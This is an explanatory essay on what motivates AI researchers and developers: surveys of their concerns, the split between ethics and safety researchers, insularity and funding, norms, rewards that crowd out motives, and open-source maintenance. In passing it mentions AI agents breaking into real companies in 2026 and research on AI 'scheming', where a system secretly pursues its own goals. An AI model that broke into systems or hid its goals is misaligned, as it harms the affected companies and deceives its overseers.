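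In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments for taking AI risk seriously, and asked in various ways whether they would work on alignment. Many seemed to treat this as a question about whether alignment offered a project close to their current work. Those who expected human-level AI sooner were more interested, and hardly anyone who thought it would never come was concerned about the risk.

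Five or six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again and 82 replied. About half said the conversation had lasting effects on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said they had done something new at work as a result. None of those who acted had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so what people say about a career change seems to be a poor guide to what they do next. These results could overstate the effect, because the researchers had agreed to spend up to an hour discussing the future of AI, and Gates had tried to persuade them before asking whether the conversation had affected them.

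### What other AI researchers worry about

Safety researchers are a small and unusual part of the profession. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a June and July 2024 survey of people who had recently published AI papers. The researchers invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, mostly from universities. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, 3,718 people answered. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 per cent and existential risk for 3.4 per cent.

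Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls this a corrective to media coverage of human extinction. The finding does suggest that most AI researchers don't see their role as protecting humanity from disaster. But a question about their greatest worry doesn't show what else they think deserves attention, and researchers who named a different worry may still want precautions against extinction.

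Field (2025) asked a broader question in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got a very different answer. Of 111 respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate these risks. These views are compatible, and if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth held both. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

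The results of each survey also suit the people who ran it. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that debate about AI gives too much attention to speculative dangers, and they had to sort thousands of free-text answers by hand. Field had funding from a fellowship for safety researchers and took his list of common objections from Gates's interviews. About a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so. Both surveys also predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which may have changed some minds.

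Field found that many experts barely knew the concepts safety researchers use. 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. However, the correlation was weak (−0.23), and worried people may read more about what worries them. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, which for most of them included arguments about AI risk, but it barely changed their views. Gates's interviewees reported more change, perhaps because a long conversation lets people raise their own objections, or because it is awkward to tell an interviewer that the conversation had no effect.

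### The ethics community

The wider profession's worries are often closer to those of another community, which studies bias, privacy violations, surveillance and other harms that AI systems already cause. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the sex of up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition of safety research that includes this work. Yet the two communities have largely separate conferences and reading lists, and many members of one would dislike being mistaken for members of the other.

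Ethics researchers and those who worry about extinction also differ in some of their motives. An ethics researcher can often meet the people she is trying to protect, and she may be one of them. A woman who tests whether hiring software rejects women is defending herself as well as helping strangers. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men named bias as their main worry. A researcher who worries about extinction is also a potential victim, but so is everyone else, so she has no particular group to feel loyal to.

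Ethics researchers have also lost jobs over their convictions. Gebru lost hers at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru. If commitment is judged by what people give up, these losses are at least as good evidence of it as refusing an offer from Meta.

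Critics mainly object that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now, and flatters companies by making their products sound almost supernaturally powerful. O'Donovan and colleagues partly agree, arguing that safety research has put long-term, speculative risks ahead of more immediate and unequally distributed ones. Respondents to their survey mentioned bias, privacy, inequality and the concentration of power, taken together, about twice as often as existential risk and alignment. Many safety researchers reply that extinction would harm everyone, including the people biased systems harm today.

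The disagreement between ethics and safety researchers is partly about evidence and priorities, but identity probably makes it worse. Akerlof and Kranton describe an experiment at an Oklahoma summer camp, where two groups of boys developed their own customs while apart and then met for a tournament. Name-calling and fights followed. Ethics and safety researchers also formed separate groups before they competed for grants and legislators' attention.

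### The cost of a close community

Critics of the safety community think it has become too closed to notice its mistakes. Transformer describes researchers who live with, date and work alongside one another in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One common reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

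A community like this keeps its members well. Someone whose housemates, partner and closest friends all work on safety would lose much more than a job by leaving, and she might lose some of it merely by deciding that her friends are wrong. The same ties make their agreement less informative. Averaging 100 independent estimates of a risk removes most of the individual errors. But if those errors have a correlation of 0.3, because everyone has read the same posts and argued with the same people, the average is only as accurate as that of about three independent people. (With *n* people and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).)

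The field's money also comes from few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has roots in effective altruism and has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which makes the criticism more credible, since outlets usually have reason to avoid offending their largest donor. Another big funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, collapsed in 2022, within a year of its launch, when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

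A dominant funder can narrow research without asking anyone to agree with it, because researchers notice which proposals get funded. Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a lighter explanation of its appeal to academics: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza.

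Other researchers have compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to 1970s experiments that claimed to teach apes language. They think a tight-knit group worried about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The group could still be right, and AI agents have since broken into real companies, but its worry makes independent checking more valuable.

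Many insiders agree with the critics. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Insularity and too little independent thought were among their most common answers to a question about the field's mistakes. Respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey likewise described a small community in which a few thought leaders have too much influence. A group that readily says this about itself can't be punishing all dissent. The 17 experts also disagreed with one another about a good deal. Seven broadly accepted the standard story, in which a misaligned AI system takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. However, the interviewer had looked for people with diverse opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available.

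The community's best defence is that for years hardly anyone else would do the work. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to the suspicion people feel towards a religious recruiter. Government funding agencies showed little interest. In the identity model, a young researcher who chose alignment in an ordinary computer science department lost standing among the people she saw every day. She could bear that more easily if she had a second group whose respect she valued and a donor willing to pay her.

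This explains why the field needed a close community at the start, but it is a much weaker reason for insularity now. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities, so people who want to study it no longer need protection from their colleagues' contempt. Speed is a better reason for researchers to keep relying on people they know. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

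Researchers could post their work quickly and still let outsiders check it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on Ahmed's study, proposes that they document their claims, publish their research materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders needn't rely on reputation. This would take time, and researchers who expect human-level AI soonest would probably be the least willing to do it.

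## Professional norms, and when rewards strengthen or weaken them

Most people who build AI don't belong to the safety community, so they have little reason to care what its members think of them. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) considers how to make such developers want to build safe systems. He contrasts extrinsic measures, such as laws and fines, which push developers towards beneficial designs regardless of what they want, with intrinsic measures, which change what they want. Earlier proposals were mostly extrinsic. Baum argues that intrinsic measures matter at least as much, partly because developers' attitudes can determine whether extrinsic measures work. He found little research on AI developers, so he drew on better-studied fields such as environmental protection.

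### Changing what developers want

The most direct measure is to build social norms inside research groups. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes how researchers who openly promote safe AI might do this by forming groups, recruiting colleagues and holding conferences. People learn from a group both what others do and what others approve of, and the two can have opposite effects. Wesley Schultz and colleagues (2007) told Californian households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut down, but light users used more unless the message included a smiling face to show approval. Similarly, a careful laboratory that learns it tests more than its rivals may test less, unless people it respects also praise it.

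People judge a warning partly by who gives it, so it helps if the messenger is respected. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. A senior AI researcher found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work very interesting but said that most of its people weren't AI researchers. Several interviewees saw the safety community as separate from AI research, with Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, as a prominent exception. A messenger also has to seem impartial, which is hard for a chief executive whose company sells the technology he warns about.

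Framing means choosing how to describe a situation. Baum advises against calling AI development a race, since a hasty winner may end up with a very unsafe system. He also suggests describing AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and assuring them that safety doesn't threaten their jobs, because people resist criticism that threatens their livelihood or self-respect. Names can affect behaviour. Varda Liberman and colleagues (2004) had people play the same game under two names, and about twice as many cooperated in the "Community Game" as in the "Wall Street Game". But Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that a similar effect vanished when the second player could see what the first had done. The name had apparently changed what players expected of each other. If so, renaming the AI race won't slow down companies that can see their rivals racing.

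Baum also suggests attaching stigma to AI that isn't beneficial. The forum post *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* goes further and calls for moral condemnation of those who lead, fund, lobby for or work in the AI industry. Fear of disapproval does deter people, but its effect depends on whether the disapproval is directed at an act or a person. An engineer whose colleagues call her testing careless can test more carefully, but if they call her evil because of her employer, she has a reason to seek out friends who disagree. Stigma might also persuade the most conscientious staff to leave, while having little effect on the rest.

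Allies are outside organisations that want safe AI and have money to offer, such as car manufacturers and the military. Researchers who hope for their funding will try to satisfy them, and may come to share their standards. Relying on allies is the weakest of the six measures, because an ally may want AI that is reliable for its own purposes without wanting it to be safe for everyone else. The US military's dispute with Anthropic is one example.

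The remaining measure is to have researchers say publicly that they care about safe AI, and to remind them when they fall short. It relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct contradicts their beliefs. Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues (1992) tested the method on 80 swimmers at a university pool during a water shortage. Some signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers and then answered questions about their own wasteful habits. Their showers lasted about three and a half minutes, compared with five minutes for swimmers nobody had approached. The showers of those who only signed the poster or only answered the questions fell in between.

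People can also relieve the discomfort by dropping the commitment, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, or by persuading themselves that they have kept it. Everitt and colleagues write that dissonance may lead researchers to believe they want safe AI. A researcher could sincerely believe this and still misjudge whether her system is safe, so a promise is more useful if it is specific enough for others to check. Askell and colleagues suggest that a developer might create an incentive for itself to behave in a certain way, which would make the promise harder to abandon.

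### When an outside rule backfires

Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their pets generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Baum uses this example to show that a rule people welcome needs little policing. A rule they resent may do harm. For instance, some people think a constitutional amendment against flag burning would lead to more of it, because burning a flag would become a protest against the ban. Something like this happened after Congress passed an ordinary law against flag burning in 1989. Within days of it taking effect, protesters burned flags in Seattle and on the Capitol steps.

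AI companies have little reason to break a rule to make a point. A more realistic worry, which Everitt and colleagues also attribute to Baum, is that researchers would look for ways around regulations. One AI researcher told Nathan and Hyams that most people advancing AI capabilities would largely oppose any governance of their research. But a senior microbiologist said that scientists in his field respect the rules on research ethics because they would otherwise lose their funding and an accident could hurt them too. Scientists can evidently get used to outside rules when their work depends on following them. Baum's warning is a good reason to consult developers before writing a rule, but it is weak evidence that rules for AI would make things worse.

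### How a norm holds or collapses

Many people will cooperate only if enough others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would pay into a common fund for each amount that others might pay. Half would pay more if others paid more, and nearly a third would pay nothing regardless of what others paid. Most of those who matched others gave slightly less than the others' average, so cooperation tends to decay even in groups where most people are willing to cooperate.

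Suppose ten engineers have agreed to write up every failed safety test. One does it regardless of what the others do. Another does it if one colleague does, another needs two, and so on up to an engineer who needs all nine others. The first engineer starts, the second joins her, and eventually all ten take part.

Now suppose the engineer who would write up failed tests even if nobody else did is replaced by someone who never does. The colleague who needed all nine others to do it sees only eight, so he stops. The one who needed eight then sees seven and stops too. This continues until nobody writes up failed tests, although nine of the ten engineers are the same people.

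If each of those nine engineers needed to see only four colleagues take part, they would carry on after the first engineer left, because each would still see eight others. But she could never have started the norm alone. Three colleagues would have had to join her, perhaps because a manager or a law required it, before the other six followed. Once all ten were taking part, the requirement could be dropped and the norm would survive. An outside rule can therefore help build a habit of cooperation as well as damage one.

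People decide whether to cooperate based on how many others they believe are cooperating, and they may be wrong. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees often described themselves as unusual in their profession for caring about governance. They may have been right, since people who care about a subject are more likely to agree to an interview about it. But researchers may also care more than they admit to one another. Alignment researchers in Berg and colleagues' survey misjudged their own community in a similar way. If AI developers underestimate their colleagues' concern, publishing the results of an anonymous survey would be an easy way to strengthen the norm.

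Companies also make their restraint conditional. Anthropic's policy of not pausing when it lacks a significant lead is a form of conditional cooperation that requires a great deal from rivals. Enforcing a norm between companies also burdens whoever does it. In Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, a careful developer that gives up some of its own payoff to reward other careful developers always does worse than a careful developer that doesn't, so the practice is hard to sustain. When developers in the model can reward or punish each other, the results resemble those with punishment alone.

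Many companies that make DNA to order follow a norm of this kind, through a voluntary consortium that screens orders for dangerous sequences. A scientist who helped to set it up told Nathan and Hyams that he had to confront people who thought a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. The consortium covers about 80 per cent of orders, an impressive share for a voluntary scheme, but anyone who wants a dangerous sequence can try the companies outside it. AI developers would have the same problem with any norm that one careless company could defeat, and would probably need a law to bind the last few companies.

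### What developers do about ethical concerns

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that developers' shared views about which systems are unethical effectively constrain what AI companies build. Written norms seem to have less influence. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of short ethical dilemmas. Participants who were told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, made much the same decisions as the rest.

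This result is good evidence that showing developers a code isn't enough to change their decisions. It is weaker evidence about a code that colleagues discuss and employers enforce. A doctor who breaks her profession's rules can lose her licence, but programmers don't need a licence to work. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so participants had nothing to gain by ignoring the code.

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns from their own work and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The researchers had looked for people with concerns, so these numbers don't measure how common such concerns are among practitioners.

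The outcome of raising a concern depended on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a possible flaw in software that simulated construction cranes. His colleagues took the report seriously because there had been several well-known crane accidents, and they investigated and found a data-entry error. A developer of virtual-reality software suggested making it usable with one hand, and her company told her that nobody had asked for it. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, objected to payday lending but felt unable even to raise the matter, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

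Some of the practitioners proposed technical fixes or bargained with managers, and some resigned. Money worries, insecure immigration status and their employers' priorities limited what they could do. This is a serious problem for Baum's approach, because these people already wanted to build better systems. Widder and colleagues conclude that developers who can spot an ethical problem need more power to fix it, especially collective power, which open letters and walkouts are attempts to gain.

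Other developers avoid having such concerns. Nathan and Hyams describe an "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that leaves little room for policy questions. A senior AI researcher told them he preferred not to think about policy, which he found boring and distressing. A computer scientist said people in his field know someone will have to create institutions to control AI but consider it somebody else's job. Baum's measures seem better suited to these researchers than to Widder's frustrated engineers.

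*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill et al., 2020) is the closest to a direct test on AI developers. About 400 engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, their training data and what they knew about bias. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Engineers with better data also worked harder and responded more to incentives, which accounted for about a third of the better data's benefit. An employer that wants its staff to care about fairness may therefore benefit from giving them the means to achieve it, such as better data.

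### When rewards crowd out other motives

In 1971, Edward Deci had 24 students solve puzzles that most of them enjoyed. He paid half of them for each puzzle they solved in the second of three sessions, and watched what they did when he left them alone. In the last session, when he offered no money, the students he had paid spent less time on the puzzles than they had in the first. The experiment was small, but it helped start decades of research on crowding out.

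Self-determination theory, which Deci developed with Richard Ryan, explains the result through three psychological needs: to feel competent, to feel that one acts by choice (autonomy) and to feel connected to others. A reward that people experience as control weakens their autonomy, while praise for good work strengthens their sense of competence. *Psychological Frameworks for Persuasive Information and Communications Technologies* (2018) warns that threats, imposed goals and orders without reasons can all backfire, and that the conduct they produce is likely to stop when the pressure does. In its example, an organisation that rewards engineers for submitting proposals should expect more of them, but engineers who once wrote proposals for their own sake may come to write them for the reward.

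Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments in a meta-analysis. People who expected a tangible reward for completing a task later spent less of their free time on it, by about a third of a standard deviation. Positive feedback increased that time by a similar amount, and unexpected rewards made little difference. The psychologist Judy Cameron disputed the wider claim that rewards are harmful. In a later analysis, she and two colleagues found that rewards reduced interest only in tasks people already liked, and could increase interest in dull ones.

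This evidence suggests that a company would be unwise to tie pay to results for interpretability work that researchers find fascinating. It could more safely pay them extra to read thousands of test transcripts. However, most of these experiments measured enjoyment. A researcher who checks transcripts to protect people may react differently, because the work still protects people when she is paid for it.

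Penalties can also weaken a sense of duty. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. The small fine may also have led them to think that lateness wasn't serious, or that nothing worse would happen to them.

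The size of a payment matters too. In another experiment, reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. The students got about 28 right when they weren't paid for correct answers, 23 when they earned a tenth of a shekel for each one, and 34 when they earned a whole shekel.

Bénabou and Tirole's work on prosocial behaviour offers another explanation for such results, based on reputation. In an invented example, a developer who reports a flaw in a colleague's model loses 6 points in time and awkwardness. Twenty conscientious developers each value making the report at 2 points. Anyone who reports also gains a reputation for being conscientious, worth 5 points multiplied by the share of reporters who are conscientious. Without a payment, only the conscientious developers report, so that share is 1 and each of them gains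 2 + 5 = 7 points, more than the 6 they lose. Their colleagues don't report, because they would gain only the 5 points from reputation, too little to offset the loss.

The company then offers a bounty that is worth 1 to the conscientious developers but 7 to fifteen colleagues who badly want the money. Those fifteen start reporting flaws. If the conscientious developers keep reporting too, they are only 20 of the 35 reporters, and the reputation is worth about 2.9. Each now gets 2 + 1 + 2.9 = 5.9, slightly less than the 6 needed to make reporting worthwhile, so they stop. The bounty reduces the number of people who report flaws from 20 to 15. A bounty five times as large would get the conscientious developers reporting again, because 2 + 5 is more than 6 even if reporting does nothing for their reputation.

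This kind of crowding out should be weaker when nobody is watching. Ariely and colleagues found that paying people increased their effort for a charity when they worked in private, but hardly at all when others would learn what they had done.

### Bounties, bonuses and legal duties

Nguyen and colleagues propose that rewards would make AI developers more willing to account for their decisions, though this is untested. Drawing on self-determination theory, they argue that rewards increase a developer's sense of competence and autonomy, and that sanctions, which might include fines and public criticism, reduce both. They reviewed 24 studies of sanctions in AI. They suggest bug bounties as a promising reward, which pay people for finding and reporting flaws. Twitter (now X) has offered bounties for finding bias in an algorithm.

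Nguyen and colleagues too readily apply findings about praise to money. They support the claim about competence with research on positive feedback, but a bounty is a tangible reward that people expect, and rewards of that kind reduced motivation in the meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan. Nguyen and colleagues do specify that the reward should leave developers a free choice, which would help preserve motivation.

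Bounties seem most promising for outsiders, who have no professional duty to look for flaws in a company's model, so the payment has little to crowd out. Employees who already report flaws as part of their job are more like the conscientious developers in the example, and a small bounty might insult them. Bounties also suit flaws that someone can demonstrate, which rules out objections like the payday lender's that the whole business was wrong.

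Bonuses for safety work also lead people to concentrate on whatever earns the bonus. If a company pays for each completed safety test, staff have a reason to run many easy tests and neglect a vague worry that might take a month to investigate. Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues (2014) reviewed 40 years of research on motivation and performance and found that incentives were the better predictor of how much people did, while intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of how well they did it. Bonuses should therefore work best for routine tasks that a manager can check.

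It is unclear how any of this applies to employees with millions of dollars in shares. A $5,000 bonus will hardly change how such a person lives, so she may take it mainly as a sign of what her employer thinks of her work. Public thanks from a researcher she admires might motivate her more and cost nothing. But the experiments on rewards mostly involved students and small sums, and nobody seems to have repeated them with rich engineers.

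A legal duty could fail in the same way as the day-care fine if the penalty is small. California's law on frontier AI limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, which a large company could treat as a price. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or up to €1.5 billion for a company with sales of €50 billion, and few companies would consider that a price worth paying. The day-care study also has limited relevance to laws, because lawmakers usually declare the conduct wrong, while the centres only announced a charge.

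Legal duties could also strengthen the position of employees who already care. The developer who asked for one-handed controls had no answer when her company told her that nobody wanted them. If the law had required them, she could have said so, and her manager would have had to explain a refusal to the company's lawyers. But a duty that consists mostly of paperwork could lead engineers to see safety as the lawyers' job.

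AI companies could test some of these predictions on themselves. A company might choose half of its teams at random, reward them for reporting safety problems, and withdraw the reward after six months. If serious reports from those teams then fell below their original level while the other teams' reports held steady, the reward would have crowded out a motive that employees had before it was introduced.

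## Why people build and maintain shared tools

AI researchers rely on a great deal of infrastructure they didn't build, including software libraries, datasets, test suites for models, tools for studying a model's internal calculations, and free courses that teach newcomers to use them. Most of it is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. Because open-source software is a public good, theory predicts that people will produce too little of it, yet programmers have been giving software away for decades. *Invisible Labor* (Lange, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to businesses.

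The person who starts a tool solves an interesting problem, puts her name on the result and perhaps publishes a paper that others will cite. Maintaining the tool is a different job, and users seldom notice it until no one is doing it. It involves answering questions, checking other people's code and repairing whatever breaks when a related program changes.

### Careers or enjoyment

In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) asked why thousands of excellent programmers would work for nothing. They doubted that altruism was the main reason, because many of the beneficiaries are large companies and nobody had explained why programmers should be more altruistic than other workers. They argued that a programmer contributes if the immediate and delayed benefits together outweigh the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. The immediate benefits include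 any wages, the use of the improved program and the enjoyment of the work. The delayed benefits are better job offers, easier access to investors and the admiration of other programmers. They call these delayed benefits a signalling incentive, because programmers get them by showing how good they are.

Signalling works best when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result shows a lot about ability. Open-source projects do well on all three. An employer can read the code, see who wrote it and judge whether the problem was hard. Outsiders can't see code written inside a company, and a supervisor may deserve part of the credit for it.

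Lerner and Tirole based their argument on three projects: the Apache web server, the Perl programming language and the email program Sendmail. The founders all needed the software for their own jobs, and companies such as IBM later hired many Apache contributors. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues tested the career effect more directly by following contributors to three Apache projects from 1998 to 2002. Contributing more did not raise a programmer's wages, but a higher rank in the Apache community was associated with wages 13 to 27 per cent higher. This fits well with the idea that rank signals skill, since an employer can look up a rank more easily than it can assess hundreds of small repairs. The wage difference doesn't establish that anyone contributed in order to be paid more.

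*Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005) reports a 2001–2002 survey of 684 developers on 287 projects hosted by the website SourceForge. About a third of the developers contacted took part. Each could choose up to three reasons for working on a particular project. About 40 per cent counted as paid, either because someone paid them directly or because a supervisor knew they did the work in office hours.

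| Reason for contributing | All (%) | Volunteers (%) | Paid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Needs the software for work | 33.8 | 19.3 | 55.7 |
| Believes source code should be open | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Needs the software outside work | 29.7 | 37.0 | 18.9 |
| Feels an obligation, as a user of open-source software | 28.6 | 29.6 | 26.9 |
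| To enhance professional status | 17.5 | 13.9 | 22.8 |
| To enhance reputation in the community | 11.0 | 12.0 | 9.5 |

Taken at face value, these answers suggest that enjoyment, usefulness and obligation motivate developers more than signalling does. But better skills also lead to better jobs, and people may be reluctant to admit that they want status. Lakhani and Wolf therefore also examined what predicted how many hours developers worked. Feeling creative had the strongest positive effect, nearly twice that of being paid or of liking the team and about three times that of caring about reputation. However, their full model explained only 18 per cent of the variation in hours, and people may feel most creative on the projects they have already decided to spend the most time on.

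Lakhani and Wolf also found no sign that pay crowded out developers' intrinsic motivation. Developers who were both paid and creative did not work fewer hours than the separate effects of pay and creativity would suggest. But pay was not randomly assigned, so this result does not rule out crowding out.

The two accounts disagree most about fun. Lerner and Tirole found it a puzzling explanation, because a programmer in a commercial team could enjoy the same intellectual challenges. Lakhani and Wolf answer that people enjoy work most when it is neither too hard nor too easy for them, and that open-source developers can choose such projects, while employees often can't. This answer is more convincing for someone deciding what to build than for a maintainer, because her users' problems determine what she has to do.

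Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, put questions from the early surveys to 242 contributors in 2020. They found that 93 per cent agreed that they contributed to learn and improve their skills, 91 per cent for fun, 85 per cent out of altruism, 67 per cent for their careers and 28 per cent for pay. The percentages are higher than Lakhani and Wolf's partly because respondents could agree with as many reasons as they liked. Reputation had become more important relative to other motives since the early 2000s. Motives also changed with experience. People with at least 15 years in open source had often moved towards altruism, while those with three years or less had often moved towards career, fun, fellowship and learning. These findings rely on people's memories of why they began, and the survey missed contributors who had lost interest altogether.

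A larger survey by the Linux Foundation (2020) and Harvard focused on contributors to the most widely used projects and had almost 1,200 respondents. Their three main reasons for contributing were needing a feature or fix, enjoying learning, and wanting creative or enjoyable work, though more than half were paid for open-source work. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic and More Findings* (2020), 56 per cent said this work had been important in getting their current job, and 55 per cent said it had improved their pay or prospects.

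Lerner and Tirole seem to be right that contributing often helps a career, and Lakhani and Wolf also seem to be right that most contributors think mainly of other reasons for doing it. Career rewards may still matter to people who don't think about them much, since a programmer whose hobby leads to a good job can afford to keep up the hobby.

### Why maintenance is neglected

Signalling theory predicts that programmers will neglect maintenance. Lerner and Tirole expected weak incentives to write documentation, help users, design simple interfaces or keep new versions compatible with old ones, because this work mainly benefits people who are less able to judge a programmer's talent. They also thought volunteers might abandon a project too early once it became less popular, as seems to have happened to the text editor XEmacs. Perl's supporters tried to set up an institute to get the less glamorous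 work done. The attempt failed, although Lerner and Tirole suspected the personalities involved were partly to blame.

Suppose a researcher writes a tool that takes time worth 10 points to her. She gets 5 points from enjoying the work, 3 from using the tool and 4 from her improved reputation. The total is 12, so she goes ahead. Maintaining the tool for another year also takes time worth 10 points, but she now gets only 2 points from enjoyment and 1 from reputation. She still gets 3 from using the tool, and she feels an obligation to its users worth 5, so her total is 11 and she continues. Then she changes research topic and no longer needs the tool. Her total falls to 8 and she stops, although a payment worth slightly more than 2 points would have kept her maintaining it. Someone in the same position who felt no obligation to the users would need a payment worth more than 7.

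A maintainer's commitment can make her seem like a bargain to hire, but it also lets users take advantage of her. An employer can pay less to a worker who believes in its mission, according to Besley and Ghatak's model, but a company that downloads a volunteer's code pays her nothing. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* quotes a report by Miranda Heath, who argues that people who work for love and share the results freely are vulnerable to exploitation.

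Many projects would be in trouble if a single person left. Programmers call the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before a project stopped its "truck factor". Lange and colleagues cite a study in which 57 per cent of projects had a truck factor of one and 25 per cent a truck factor of two.

XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, shows what can go wrong when a shared tool depends on an unpaid volunteer. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, had said that mental health problems limited his time. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code for about two years while other accounts complained that Collin was slow, and Collin eventually shared control with Jia Tan. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers that used the software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it only because he noticed that logging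 in took half a second longer than usual.

GitHub, the main website for sharing code, records who wrote each change but not who calmed an argument or encouraged a beginner. Lange and colleagues interviewed 19 contributors about this "invisible labor" and concluded that it reduces turnover and makes a project look more legitimate, which helps it attract funding. All the contributors came from projects that already had grants, so unfunded projects may have different problems. Still, the finding suggests that people get the least public credit for some of the work that keeps a project going.

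More volunteers don't always make a maintainer's job easier, because somebody has to check each contribution. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (Linåker, 2024) distinguishes maintainers' work from contributors' work and describes how growing demands can exhaust maintainers until they abandon their projects. AI has made bad contributions very easy to produce. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its payments for reports of security flaws because people were sending in so many worthless ones, many of them written by AI.

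Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* describes a survey in which 22 per cent of maintainers had quit a project and another 36 per cent had considered it. The most common reasons were competing priorities (54 per cent), loss of interest (51 per cent) and burnout (44 per cent), while 38 per cent said the pay was too low to be worthwhile. Paying maintainers would therefore not keep all of them, although it could relieve some of the competing priorities by letting them maintain software during working hours.

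Pay may matter most for the dull but necessary parts of the job. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey spent an average of 2.27 per cent of their contribution time on security and had little desire to spend more. Tidelift (2024) found that 60 per cent of maintainers were unpaid, and that paid maintainers were 55 per cent more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift's business is arranging for companies to pay maintainers, so it had an interest in this result, and companies probably choose to pay for projects that are already well run. But the experiments on crowding out also support this idea, since rewards did little harm to people's interest in tasks they found boring.

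### Data work

*Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work*, a 2021 study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, takes its title from an interviewee's remark. The researchers interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes purposes, such as health care and wildlife conservation, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes further problems that may not appear until people are using the system. For instance, rain or dust on a sensor can ruin the predictions of a model trained on clean readings.

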